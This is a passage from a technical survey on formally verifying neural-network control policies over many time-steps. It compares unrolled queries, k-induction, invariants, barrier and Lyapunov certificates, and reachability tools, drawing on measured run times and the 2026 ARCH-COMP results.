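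The form of the property affects how hard the cases are to rule out. A left-cycle query requires all twelve copies to turn left, so the solver can discard a case as soon as it shows that any one copy won't. If a policy never turns left when the target is in a certain direction, a single copy may be enough to settle the query. A safety query is satisfied if a bad state occurs at any step, so a proof of safety has to rule out a bad state at every step.

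The width of the input ranges can affect query time more than the number of steps does. Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to verify two properties of Aurora. The first is that Aurora should not keep its sending rate unchanged forever in excellent network conditions. whiRL found no violation for any number of steps k up to 10, and the queries took seconds. Queries for the second, the heavy-loss liveness property, took hours at k = 7 and 8 and reached a 24-hour limit at k = 9.

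Both properties use the same network, and every query that finished returned UNSAT. But the first property fixes ten of Aurora's 30 inputs at 1, while the second allows those ten any value of 2 or more. The other 20 inputs have the same narrow ranges in both. Narrower input ranges give tighter bounds, which probably explains most of the difference.

Policies with the same size and input ranges can differ greatly in how often their queries end without an answer. Amir and colleagues posed 520 cycle queries for each training algorithm, and 270 ended without an answer for DDQN, 113 for Reinforce and 68 for PPO. These differences must come from the weights and from the margin used in each algorithm's queries. The unresolved queries are therefore not a random sample, which can bias any count of unsafe policies.

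Hosseini and colleagues checked whether a controller with 32 recurrent units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever, using four limits on the pole's angle. Their tool proved the strictest limit, π/40, in 41.3 seconds, but took over two hours on π/20 and timed out at 10,000 seconds on π/30 and π/10. The π/40 proof already settled the other three, because a pole that never tilts past π/40 never tilts past a larger angle. Hosseini and colleagues don't explain the difference in times, saying only that this controller was more challenging to verify. When one property implies others like this, it makes sense to try the strictest first and skip any that a proof already covers.

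### Why memory grows too

At each split, a solver works on one case and stores the other for later. If it finishes each branch before starting the next, it stores at most one postponed case per ReLU on the current path, or 384 cases for a twelve-step navigation query. But many solvers pick the most promising case from anywhere in the search, or work on several at once, and their list of open cases can grow with the number of splits.

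Each stored case also takes more memory when the horizon is longer. Suppose a solver stores only a lower and an upper bound for each ReLU, at 8 bytes per bound, and each step has 32 ReLUs. A case then takes 512 bytes for one step and 6,144 bytes for twelve, so 2 GB holds about 3.9 million one-step cases but only about 325,000 twelve-step cases. Real solvers store more per case, and longer queries usually produce more cases.

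Other tools compute the exact set of values a network can produce and store it as polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. When a ReLU's switching boundary passes through a polytope, the tool has to cut it in two, so the number of pieces can double with each ReLU. The pieces left after one step become the starting sets for the next. Tools that run on graphics processors handle many cases in one batch and keep the bounds and coefficients for all of them in the processor's memory. With a longer network, fewer cases fit into a batch, and the average time per case goes up.

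In the navigation study, Amir and colleagues set a memory limit of 2 GB. Some queries timed out, but none reached the memory limit.

### Measured run times by horizon

Hosseini and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They trained a recurrent policy with two layers of 32 units to land a simulated spacecraft in wind, and asked whether its angle stays below a limit after t steps. They compared three methods. RNSVerify, an older tool, unrolls the recurrent network into one large feed-forward network. The second method adds each step's variables and constraints directly to a mixed-integer problem. The third does the same but computes bounds first, so that it can settle some ReLUs in advance. These are the run times in seconds for a limit of π/30:

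| Steps | Full unrolling | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with bounds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Each extra step multiplied the time by about 4.4 on average with full unrolling and by about 1.8 with the direct encoding. The third method took almost no time for the first three steps because bounds alone answered those queries. From the fourth step on, the bounds were too loose to answer any query alone, and the time grew by a factor of about 1.5 per step.

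In Hosseini and colleagues' own figures, computing bounds first makes the direct encoding about 1.3 to 4 times as fast from four steps on, across all three angle limits they tried. This is less than the speedup of around ten times that they state for larger horizons.

The other studies give only rough times, but we can estimate growth factors from them:

- **Aurora under heavy loss:** seconds up to k = 3, minutes from 4 to 6, and hours at 7 and 8. Going from seconds at 3 to hours at 7 means a factor of between about 3 and 17 per step.
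- **Pensieve on a slow connection:** a few seconds at k = 2 and about an hour at k = 8, or a factor of about 3 per step.
- **The navigation policies:** seconds at one step and usually a few hours at twelve, or a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.6. This compares different properties with different margins, and it leaves out the queries that timed out.

These factors are all tiny compared with the growth in the number of possible patterns. Aurora has 48 neurons, so each extra copy multiplies that number by up to 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. Pruning removes nearly all of this growth, but the remaining growth is still exponential.

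The real horizon can also be longer than the stated one. Hosseini and colleagues tested agents that have to reach landmarks, and found that verification time grew almost exponentially with the stated horizon, t. One of their properties requires that at every step up to t, the agent reaches a landmark within another t steps, so checking it at t = 9 involves 18 steps. Marzari and colleagues point out that such properties can also enlarge the system being checked. A common method turns the property into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the property a run has fulfilled, and then checks the system and the automaton together. The combination can be exponentially larger than the original system.

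### What a faster solver buys

If each extra step multiplies the run time by g, a solver that is s times as fast as the old one can handle log s / log g more steps within the same time limit.

In a recent example of such a speed-up, Swisa and Katz trained a network to choose which ReLU Marabou should split on next and which of that ReLU's two states to try first. The network's inputs are each ReLU's current bounds and the scores that existing splitting rules give that ReLU. It first learns to imitate those rules, then learns from its own searches, where a split is penalized more if it leaves a larger share of the possible search tree to explore. The network reduced the average time by 5.88% to 56.20% compared with three existing rules.

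A 56.20% reduction in runtime makes a solver about 2.3 times as fast. The table shows how many extra steps this and other speed-ups would allow, for growth factors similar to those measured above.

| Speed-up | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 times (5.88% less time) | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2.3 times (56.20% less time) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
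| 1,000 times | 17 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.7 |

If the time doubles with each step, the learned rule's best result, a 56.20% saving, allows about 1.2 more steps in the same time. But that saving is measured against the weakest of the three existing rules. The best of them, called polarity, picks the ReLU whose input range is most evenly balanced around zero. Compared with polarity, the learned rule saved 10.2% on one set of queries and 5.88% on the other, enough for less than a fifth of a step.

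The averages also depend on the one-hour time limit. In the first set, the learned rule left 23 of 170 queries unresolved and polarity left 27, and Swisa and Katz counted each as exactly one hour. Both rules averaged about 238 seconds on the queries they solved, so the learned rule's advantage in that set came from finishing four more queries within the hour. Polarity would have needed more than an hour for them, but nobody knows how much more, so the true saving could be larger than 10.2%.

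All of these queries were about a single decision by an aircraft network, so the result may not carry over to unrolled queries. Swisa and Katz did not test a learned rule on unrolled queries, but it might even suit them, since the same ReLUs appear in every copy of the network and what the rule learns about one copy could help with the others.

Reducing the growth factor helps much more. In the spacecraft example, full unrolling completed five steps within the 10,000-second limit. The direct encoding completed ten steps in under 1,400 seconds and would reach about 13 within the limit if its time kept growing at the same rate. Full unrolling's time grows by a factor of 4.4 per step, so it would have to run more than 100,000 times as fast to reach 13 steps.

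## Proving safety at every step by induction, invariants and certificates

An UNSAT answer for twelve steps doesn't show that the thirteenth is safe. A proof that covers every step can't follow each run from its beginning, so induction instead shows that the starting states are safe and that no safe state leads to an unsafe one. The second claim concerns a single step, so a short query can prove safety over an unlimited number of steps. This argument fails for many safe systems, and most methods for unlimited horizons modify it to work on more of them.

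### k-induction

k-induction assumes that the last k states were all safe, instead of only the last one. It needs two queries. The base case is the same bounded safety query that whiRL uses:

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(x_{k−1}, x_k) and (some state from x₁ to x_k is bad)

The inductive step is:

T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(x_k, x_{k+1}) and (no state from x₁ to x_k is bad) and (x_{k+1} is bad)

The inductive step leaves out the starting condition I, so x₁ can be any state, including one that the system never reaches. If both queries return UNSAT, the system is safe at every step. If some run did reach a bad state, at least k safe states would come directly before the first bad one, because the base case rules out bad states in the first k positions. Those k states and the bad one would then satisfy the inductive-step query, which the verifier has shown to be unsatisfiable.

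An example system has four states, A, B, C and D, of which only D is bad. It starts in A and alternates between A and B. C leads to D, D leads to itself, and no state leads to C.

- **k = 1:** The base case is UNSAT because A is safe. The inductive step is SAT because C is safe and leads to D.
- **k = 2:** The base case is UNSAT because A and B are both safe. For the inductive step, the state before D must be C, and another safe state must come before C. None does, so the answer is UNSAT.

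The system is therefore safe at every step. The SAT answer at k = 1 described a real transition that the system never takes. In general, a failed inductive step gives a run from a state that may be unreachable, so it doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. The usual response is to try a larger k.

A larger k does not always help. If C could also lead to itself, the sequence C, C, …, C, D would make the inductive step fail at every k. In a system with finitely many states, we can fix this by requiring all the states in the sequence to differ, but this may not be enough when states are real numbers. Suppose that the absolute-value network again controls a system with x′ = x − |x|, which starts between 0.5 and 1, and that states of −0.5 or lower are bad. The system moves to 0 and stays there, so it is safe. But a negative state doubles at every step, so the inductive step is SAT for k = 1 (−0.3,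 −0.6), for k = 2 (−0.15, −0.3, −0.6) and for every larger k.

The inductive step is an unrolled query, so it can also time out. It can be harder than a bounded query of the same length because the run may start from any state.

### What whiRL 2.0 proved

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added k-induction to whiRL. The new version, whiRL 2.0, first searches for a violation within k steps. If it finds none, it tries the inductive step. If that step fails, it raises k by one and repeats both queries, until it has an answer or reaches a time limit.

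For liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, the inductive query is simpler:

T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(x_{k−1}, x_k) and (no state from x₁ to x_k is good)

UNSAT means that the system never goes k steps in a row without a good state, wherever it starts, so the property holds for every infinite run. SAT does not disprove the property, because it shows only a stretch of k steps without a good state, and the next state may be good.

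Amir, Schapira and Katz used k-induction to prove three properties that the first whiRL could neither prove nor refute:

| Property | k | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora eventually raises its sending rate in excellent conditions | 2 | a few seconds |
| Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate under heavy loss | 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve lowers the video resolution on a slow connection | 1 | about 20 minutes |

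The heavy-loss proof also resolves the loop queries on which the first whiRL timed out. Aurora never goes five steps without lowering its rate, so the longer loops in those queries cannot occur.

The five-step proof took hours, whereas the first whiRL needed only minutes to search for a loop of the same length. The computers may have differed, but the loop requirement probably also sped up the search by ruling out many cases. The Pensieve proof was slow even with k = 1, and it assumes that each four-second chunk of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

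The same reasoning could shorten the cycle queries in the navigation study. A robot that turns left twelve times in a row also turns left three times in a row. So if a three-copy query with the same margin returned UNSAT, the twelve-copy query would be UNSAT too, though a SAT result would leave the twelve-copy query undecided. The study ran only the twelve-copy version, and 451 of those queries ended without an answer. Nobody knows how many of them a shorter query would have resolved, but trying one would have taken little compute.

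When the inductive step keeps failing, another option is to change the policy. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes a network that steers one spacecraft towards another. The original network had two hidden layers of 256 nodes. For many regions of the state space, the verifier found counterexamples at every k the researchers tried. In one of them, the spacecraft moves steadily away from its goal for many steps before turning back. A short run ends before the turn, so the proof fails even though the spacecraft may still reach its goal. The researchers changed the reward to favour direct routes and retrained the network. The proofs then succeeded for the retrained network, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3, but the original remains unproven.

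### Finding an invariant

An invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves. If it contains no unsafe states, the system is always safe.

In the absolute-value system, the states from 0 to 1 form an invariant. This range includes all the starting states, and every state in it leads to 0. A verifier can confirm the invariant with one copy of the network by searching for an x between 0 and 1 whose next state is outside that range. It returns UNSAT because no such x exists. k-induction failed on this system because the inductive step also covers small negative states, which the system never reaches and the invariant excludes.

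Checking a proposed invariant is often much easier than finding one. whiRL 2.0 automates part of the search. The user chooses a condition on the network's output and the range to adjust, and the program uses binary search to find where the verifier's answer switches between SAT and UNSAT. This works because narrowing a range can turn SAT into UNSAT but never the reverse. Narrowing the search interval from a width of 100 to less than 0.01 takes 14 queries.

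Amir, Schapira and Katz ran two such searches on Aurora, each taking a few seconds. Aurora sometimes lowers its sending rate in excellent conditions, and the first search found a limit on how far it does so. The second found how high the ratio of packets sent to packets received must be for Aurora always to lower its rate. Among several Aurora networks with similar training rewards, some misbehaved only when the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest, while for others the absolute values mattered.

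Amir, Schapira and Katz call these results invariants, but each query covers a single decision and has no transition relation. The results hold whenever the inputs are in the stated range, and they don't show that the inputs will stay there.

A proof over a range of states holds at every time-step if the range covers every state the system can be in. whiRL 2.0 can let chosen inputs take any value. Applied this way to DeepRM, a network that schedules computing jobs, it proved within seconds that when the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks scheduling a job above waiting, however busy the machines are. The first whiRL had already found individual cases in which DeepRM tries to schedule a job with no resources free. The new proof showed that this happens whenever the queue holds identical jobs and no resources are free.

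### Automatic searches for invariants and loops

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* describes a procedure that searches for an invariant in two ways at once. The first search begins with the starting states and repeatedly adds the states the system can reach in one more step. If a step adds nothing new, the collected states are the smallest possible invariant. The second search begins with every state, reachable or not, and repeatedly computes where the system could be one step later. If all the remaining states are safe after some number of steps, only the earlier steps from the real starting states still need checking.

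Suppose the state can lie anywhere between −8 and 8, halves at every step and should never exceed 2. If it starts at 1, the first search never finishes, because it keeps finding new states: ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The second search narrows the range to between −4 and 4, then to between −2 and 2, and succeeds after two steps. For the absolute-value system, the first search succeeds instead, because the system reaches 0 and stays there.

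The procedure returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the user also checks the starting states, a step the published pseudocode omits. It is incomplete because both searches can reach their depth limit without an answer. A "false" result is reliable when the procedure uses an exact encoding. If it uses only bounds, a violation it finds may be spurious, so it has to return "unknown" instead.

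Hosseini and colleagues' procedure sometimes timed out on a cart-pole controller with a single layer of 32 recurrent units. They also tested it on two other cart-pole controllers, using a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. For a controller with two layers of 16 recurrent units, it proved all four angle limits in less than 12 seconds each. For one with a single layer of 16, it found violations of all four in less than 3 seconds each. The two-layer controller was far easier to verify than the one with a single layer of 32, although both have 32 units in total.

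For liveness properties, Hosseini and colleagues search for a lasso, the same kind of loop that whiRL's liveness query looks for. The search returns "false" if it finds a lasso, which refutes the property, and "unknown" otherwise, because failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds.

Hosseini and colleagues call this search complete, meaning that a "false" result is always correct. In the usual sense it is incomplete, and it is sound only because it never reports a property as proven.

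Their pseudocode also has a flaw, so a "false" answer can be wrong. At each step, it computes the set of states the system could be in without having reached a good state, and it reports a lasso if two of these sets overlap. But the shared state may belong to two different runs. Suppose x starts anywhere between 0 and 1, rises by 0.1 at every step and is good once it reaches 2. After one step, x lies between 0.1 and 1.1. This overlaps the starting range, so the procedure reports a lasso, although every run reaches 2 within 20 steps. A correct search must find the same state twice on a single run, as whiRL's loop formula requires.

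The methods settle different kinds of property:

| Method | "Always safe" | "Eventually good" |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling to k steps | can refute | can prove |
| Lasso search | neither | can refute |
| Invariant | can prove | can refute |
| k-induction | can prove | can prove |

Unrolling can prove an "eventually" property when every run reaches a good state within k steps. An invariant can refute such a property by showing that the system never reaches a good state.

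### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

An invariant often has a shape that is awkward to describe with a range for each input. A certificate describes that shape with a second function, often another neural network.

A barrier certificate proves safety. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes the idea for systems that change continuously. For a system that moves in steps, a function b is a barrier certificate if:

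- b(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
- b(x) > 0 for every bad state;
- whenever b(x) ≤ 0, b(x′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state x′.

The states with b(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant that contains no bad states. For the absolute-value system, b(x) = −x works. It is negative for every starting state and at least 0.5 for every bad state. From any state with x ≥ 0, the next state is 0, where b is 0.

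A Lyapunov certificate proves stability, which means that the system settles at a chosen state, such as a pendulum standing upright. If we label that state 0, a function V must satisfy:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other state;
- V(x′) < V(x) for every state x other than 0.

The certificate V behaves like stored energy that the policy reduces at every step. Its conditions involve only the current state x and the next state x′, so a query needs one copy of the policy and two of V, however long the system runs.

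Usually a verifier can check the last condition only within a limited region, and the system might leave that region while V is still falling. To rule this out, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, consider the states outside the region that the system could reach from inside it in one step. Let c be the lowest value of V among those states. If the system is inside the region with V below c, its next state has a still lower V, so it can't be one of the states outside. The same holds at every later step, so the system never leaves the region. The proof covers only the states inside the region where V is below c, even if V falls throughout the region.

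People can also do the long-term reasoning themselves, so that the verifier only has to check one decision at a time. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes one such method, VerSAILLE. An engineer writes a control envelope, a rule for which actions are allowed in each state, and proves with a proof assistant that obeying it keeps the system safe forever. Any network that a verifier shows to obey the rule is therefore safe, and researchers have demonstrated this on aircraft collision avoidance. The navigation study's collision queries resemble such a rule, but they miss some dangerous states, and Amir, Corsi and colleagues did not prove that a robot obeying them would never collide.

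### A certified pendulum

Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained a controller and a Lyapunov certificate together for an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, the angle and its rate of change. The controller has 177 parameters, and the most successful type of certificate has 342.

They first verified the square where both variables lie between −12 and 12. They divided it into cells and used a mixed-integer solver to check that V decreases in each one. The solver encoded the networks exactly but enclosed the pendulum's motion between linear bounds. They then tried to verify further rings around the square without retraining.

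Over five training runs, the certified set covered an average area of 132, or 23% of the original square. Expansion raised the average area to 821, which is larger than the original square. Training, verification and expansion together took an average of 259 seconds on a desktop computer. The proof covers every later time-step, whereas unrolling twelve of the pendulum's 0.05-second steps would cover only 0.6 seconds.

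The task is fairly easy, though, because the motor's maximum torque is about eight times what it takes to hold the pendulum horizontal. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also left out a small area around the upright position, because V changes too little there for a reliable numerical check. The proof can therefore show that the pendulum gets close to upright and stays close, but not that it settles exactly there.

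Systems with more variables are harder to verify because the number of cells grows exponentially. Ten cells per variable gives 100 cells for the pendulum, but a billion for a nine-input policy like those in the navigation study. The certificate can also be hard to check. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that checking whether a ReLU network meets the Lyapunov conditions is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for proving that no violation exists. Marzari and colleagues say that certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

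### When a certificate fails

A failed certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe or unstable, because another certificate might succeed. Yarbrough and colleagues give an example with two variables that change according to:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂

where the dot means the rate of change. Every run settles at 0, yet no polynomial can serve as a Lyapunov certificate for this system. A search restricted to polynomials would therefore fail however long it ran. Yarbrough and colleagues tried a small ReLU network instead. It divides the state space into 16 regions and is linear in each, and their first attempt broke the Lyapunov conditions in ten of them. Those failures were faults in the certificate, so their tool, Hyperlyve, uses the violating states to train it further.

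A correct certificate can fail a check too. In the pendulum experiment, the linear bounds on the motion may allow a next state that the real pendulum never reaches, and V may not decrease there. The solver may also run out of time. With another type of certificate, one of the five runs failed to verify the original square within the 15-minute limit, which does not show that its controller was unstable.

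States outside the certified set may still be safe. In the pendulum experiment, an average of 77% of the original square was initially outside the set, but the later expansion certified many more states with the same controller and certificate.

In practice, developers train a certificate, check it, add any violations to the training data and repeat. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that this loop may time out before producing a proof. It proposes checking the certificate while the system runs. At each time-step, a monitor computes an over-approximation of the states the system could reach in the near future, and a verifier checks the certificate only on those states. The guarantee therefore covers only that near future. If a check fails, the system needs a safe fallback, such as an already verified backup controller.

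## Bounding the reachable states one step at a time

A certificate can be hard to find, and an unrolled query requires too much computation at long horizons. Reachability analysis can avoid both problems by working with one copy of the network at a time. It computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, uses that set as the starting set for the second step, and repeats until it reaches the horizon.

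*ReachLipBnB* (2022) sets out this scheme for linear systems controlled by a neural network. Let F be the function that takes each state to the next, and X₀ the set of starting states. The exact reachable sets are F(X₀), F(F(X₀)) and so on, but finding them usually takes too much computation. The tool therefore starts with E₀ = X₀ and chooses each later enclosure E_{t+1} as a simple shape that contains F(E_t). The system is safe up to step T if none of E₀, …, E_T contains an unsafe state. If the system must end in a goal region, the tool also checks that E_T lies inside it.

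The simplest shape is a box, which gives a range for each state variable. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, find the box at each step by minimising and maximising each variable in turn with a mixed-integer solver. Nine variables and twelve steps make 2 × 9 × 12 = 216 problems. With 32 ReLUs, as in the navigation policies, a solver that tried every activation pattern in every problem would try about 9 × 10¹¹ patterns, compared with 3.9 × 10¹¹⁵ for one query with twelve linked copies of the policy. The worst case for the step-by-step method grows only in proportion to the number of steps. However, each box may contain states the system can't reach, and the next step starts from those states too.

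### How the error accumulates

Suppose a system has two state variables, and each step rotates the state by 45° around the origin. The system starts anywhere in the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. The true reachable set after each step is a square of the same size, upright after an even number of steps and standing on one corner after an odd number.

A tool that uses upright boxes has to enclose the tilted square in a box from −1.41 to 1.41. It then turns that whole box, including the corners that the system never reaches, and encloses the result in a box from −2 to 2. Each step makes the box √2 times as wide:

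| Steps | Largest value the system reaches | Largest value in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |
| 12 | 1 | 64 |

After twelve steps the box is 64 times as wide as the true set and has 4,096 times its area. Researchers call this the wrapping effect, and it occurs even though each box is as tight as an upright box can be.

The wrapping effect can make a stable system look unstable. Suppose each step also shrinks the state by 20%. Every run then approaches the origin, and after twelve steps neither variable can exceed 0.07. But the boxes still grow by a factor of 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13 per step, so after twelve steps they allow values up to 4.4. The boxes would shrink only if each step shrank the state by more than 29%.

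A better shape can reduce the error. In this example, adding four diagonal sides to the box would remove the error, because the new shape can describe both the upright and the tilted square exactly. But the tool would have to solve twice as many optimisation problems per step. In general, nobody knows in advance which directions the sides should face. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) chooses new directions at each step from the network's weights and the shape of its activation functions.

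### When the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set

Suppose a state of the rotating system is unsafe if its first variable is 3 or more. The boxes for the first three steps contain no such state, which proves the system is safe for three steps. *POLAR-Express* (2023) uses the same reasoning for systems that move continuously between the controller's decisions.

From the fourth step on, the boxes overlap the unsafe set. The overlap proves neither safety nor a violation, since the unsafe states in a box may all be unreachable, as they are here. The tool finishes in a fraction of a second and leaves the query unresolved. Unlike a timeout, this outcome would not change with a longer time limit. The user has to change the bounding shape, the number of steps per computation or the starting set.

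An enclosure can establish a violation only if it lies entirely inside the unsafe set, because the true states must then be unsafe too. Marzari and colleagues define a violation by this condition when describing reachability methods for single decisions. That definition is too narrow, since a policy that fails on only some of the allowed inputs also violates the property. Tools usually look for such failures with a separate search for a violating run.

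### Bounding several steps jointly

The wrapping effect arises because the tool replaces the true set with a simpler one after every step. The tool can make fewer of these replacements by putting several copies of the system into one computation and enclosing only the final states. Researchers call this *symbolic* reachability and the one-step method *concrete* reachability. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) describes one-step computations as fast but prone to becoming very loose, and joint ones as slower over long horizons but much tighter.

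In the rotating system, two steps make a turn of 90°, which maps the upright square onto itself. Six two-step computations therefore reach the twelfth step without widening the box. Three steps make a turn of 135°, so each three-step computation widens the box by a factor of √2, and after four of them the box is 4 times too wide. Longer blocks usually help, but here three-step blocks do worse than two-step blocks. A single computation over all twelve steps, which *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls one-shot reachability, would again be exact.

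Joint computations bring back the exponential worst case of unrolling, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) treats scalability as the main difficulty of the joint method.

Many tools therefore mix single-step and joint computations. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which works backwards from a target set, inserts a joint computation after a chosen number of single steps. Sidrane and Tumova automate this choice. Their algorithm first bounds one step from the starting set, then two steps jointly, then three, until it estimates that adding another step would exceed the time budget. It then moves forward in blocks of the longest length that fit the budget. On a pendulum, a cart with a rotating arm and two car controllers, it produced sets with about the same error as a hand-tuned mixture in 20–70% less time. Sidrane and Tumova could not compute the true sets, so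 they measured the error against boxes around a million simulated states.

If a mixed-integer solver stops early while bounding a variable, it still has a valid but looser bound, which the tool can use to go on to the next step. Sidrane and Tumova stop the solver early in this way, but only once the gap between its best solution and its proven bound is below 50%.

Another way to limit the computation is to simplify the network's description. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) first computes exact sets, whose complexity grows with the total number of ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. That number depends on the starting set, the network and the number of steps. To keep this number below a chosen limit, the method replaces some ReLUs with triangles that enclose their graphs. If a ReLU's input lies between −a and b, the triangle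 has area ab/2, so the replacement adds little error when either a or b is small.

Some properties depend on how the steps are linked. The left-cycle queries in the navigation study test whether one robot can turn left twelve times among the same obstacles. A box gives a range for each laser reading but doesn't record which readings occur together. After a few steps, it would probably include combinations of readings that no series of left turns could produce, and the policy might turn left on one of those.

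### Bound propagation through time

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* combines bound propagation through time, which takes little compute, with an exact method. Bound propagation runs first, starting with lower and upper bounds on the environment's state and the policy's memory. At each step it passes these bounds through the policy and the environment together to get bounds for the next step. At the horizon it checks whether the final bounds satisfy the property, and returns "true" or "unknown".

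Hosseini and colleagues demonstrate the method on the small recurrent network whose upper bound rises by 1 per step. The property to verify is that the stored value z never exceeds 2. The method returns "true" for two steps but "unknown" for three, so the second stage uses a mixed-integer solver to check the three-step case.

The first stage still helps when it fails to prove the property. Its bounds fix one of the network's three ReLUs as active or inactive at every step. Over three steps, this leaves the solver six ReLUs to split on instead of nine and reduces the number of possible activation patterns from 512 to 64.

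The published check of the final bounds is wrong for some properties. It evaluates the property's inequality at two corners, one with every variable at its lower bound and one with every variable at its upper bound. Suppose two variables lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that the first minus the second is at most 0.5. The difference is 0 at both corners, so the procedure returns "true", even though the difference is 1 when the first variable is 1 and the second is 0. A correct check uses the upper bound for each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound for each with a negative one. The error doesn't affect limits on a single variable, such as the angle of the simulated spacecraft.

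In the spacecraft experiment, bounds alone settled 7 of the 30 queries, all within the first three steps. At the third step, the bounds proved the strictest angle limit, π/30, but the results list the two looser limits, π/20 and π/10, as needing the exact solver. This is odd, because any angle below π/30 is also below the looser limits, and Hosseini and colleagues don't explain it. In a separate pendulum experiment, bounds alone settled none of the 12 cases.

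### Splitting the starting set

A tool can also tighten its enclosures by dividing the starting set into smaller boxes and following each one separately. If every piece avoids the unsafe set, the whole system is safe. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) divides the set to bound the network, and subdivides it further to follow the system's motion.

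In the rotating system, splitting makes each box start smaller, but the boxes still grow. Dividing the square into 32 × 32 pieces keeps all the boxes below 3 for twelve steps, which proves the safety property that the single box could not, but it takes 1,024 runs. Two more steps would double the width of every final box, so the pieces would have to be half as wide in both directions, and the proof would need 4,096 runs. With splitting, the total computation can therefore grow exponentially with the horizon, even though each run uses only one copy of the network at a time.

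The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of cells used to check a certificate. Tools therefore split only the variables where splitting helps most, or split again only the pieces that failed.

### The 2026 competition

Developers compare tools of this kind in a yearly competition, separate from the one for single applications of a network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach mostly enclose the reachable states in shapes more complex than boxes, such as sets with curved boundaries, while immrax uses ranges and polytopes.

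In all the benchmarks except VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the system moves continuously while the network updates its action at fixed intervals. Dividing each time window by that interval gives horizons of 10 to 50 decisions, apart from the cart-pole benchmark, which has 500. These are some of the more informative results:

| Benchmark | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
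|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unresolved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 20 | unresolved, 5.6 s | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unresolved |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 30 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
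| Spacecraft docking | 40 | unresolved, 95 s | no result | unresolved |
| Cart-pole | 500 | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unresolved, 6.5 s | no result |

(CROWN-Reach's results list a benchmark called "Balancing", which is apparently the cart-pole.)

Some benchmarks have several versions, so there are 23 cases in all. For 21 of them, at least one tool reached a result for the full starting set, with 14 proofs and 7 violations. The other two, docking and cart-pole, remain open.

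Many of these runs took seconds and covered more than the navigation study's twelve decisions, but their starting sets are often tiny. In a benchmark on controlling a spacecraft's orientation, each of the six variables starts in a range 0.01 wide, whereas the navigation study's cycle queries allow almost any laser readings.

On the double pendulum, CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds without an answer. CROWN-Reach needed 67 seconds because it divided the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach took almost 14 minutes with 72 pieces. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide as the full set in each of six variables. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take a trillion runs.

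The results in the open cases also rely on smaller starting sets. In CORA's cart-pole proof, the range of each of four variables is 40% of its original width, so the set has only 2.6% of the original volume. For docking, JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of both starting velocities.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its non-linear safety rule, which allows the spacecraft to move faster when it is further away. Another likely reason is that some starting states are very close to the speed limit. At the starting set's nearest corner, the limit is 0.403 and the highest starting speed is 0.396, so an enclosure 2% too large would overlap the unsafe set. CORA's enclosures grow enormously over the run, although simulated runs look stable.

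How a controller was trained can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the developers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the other.

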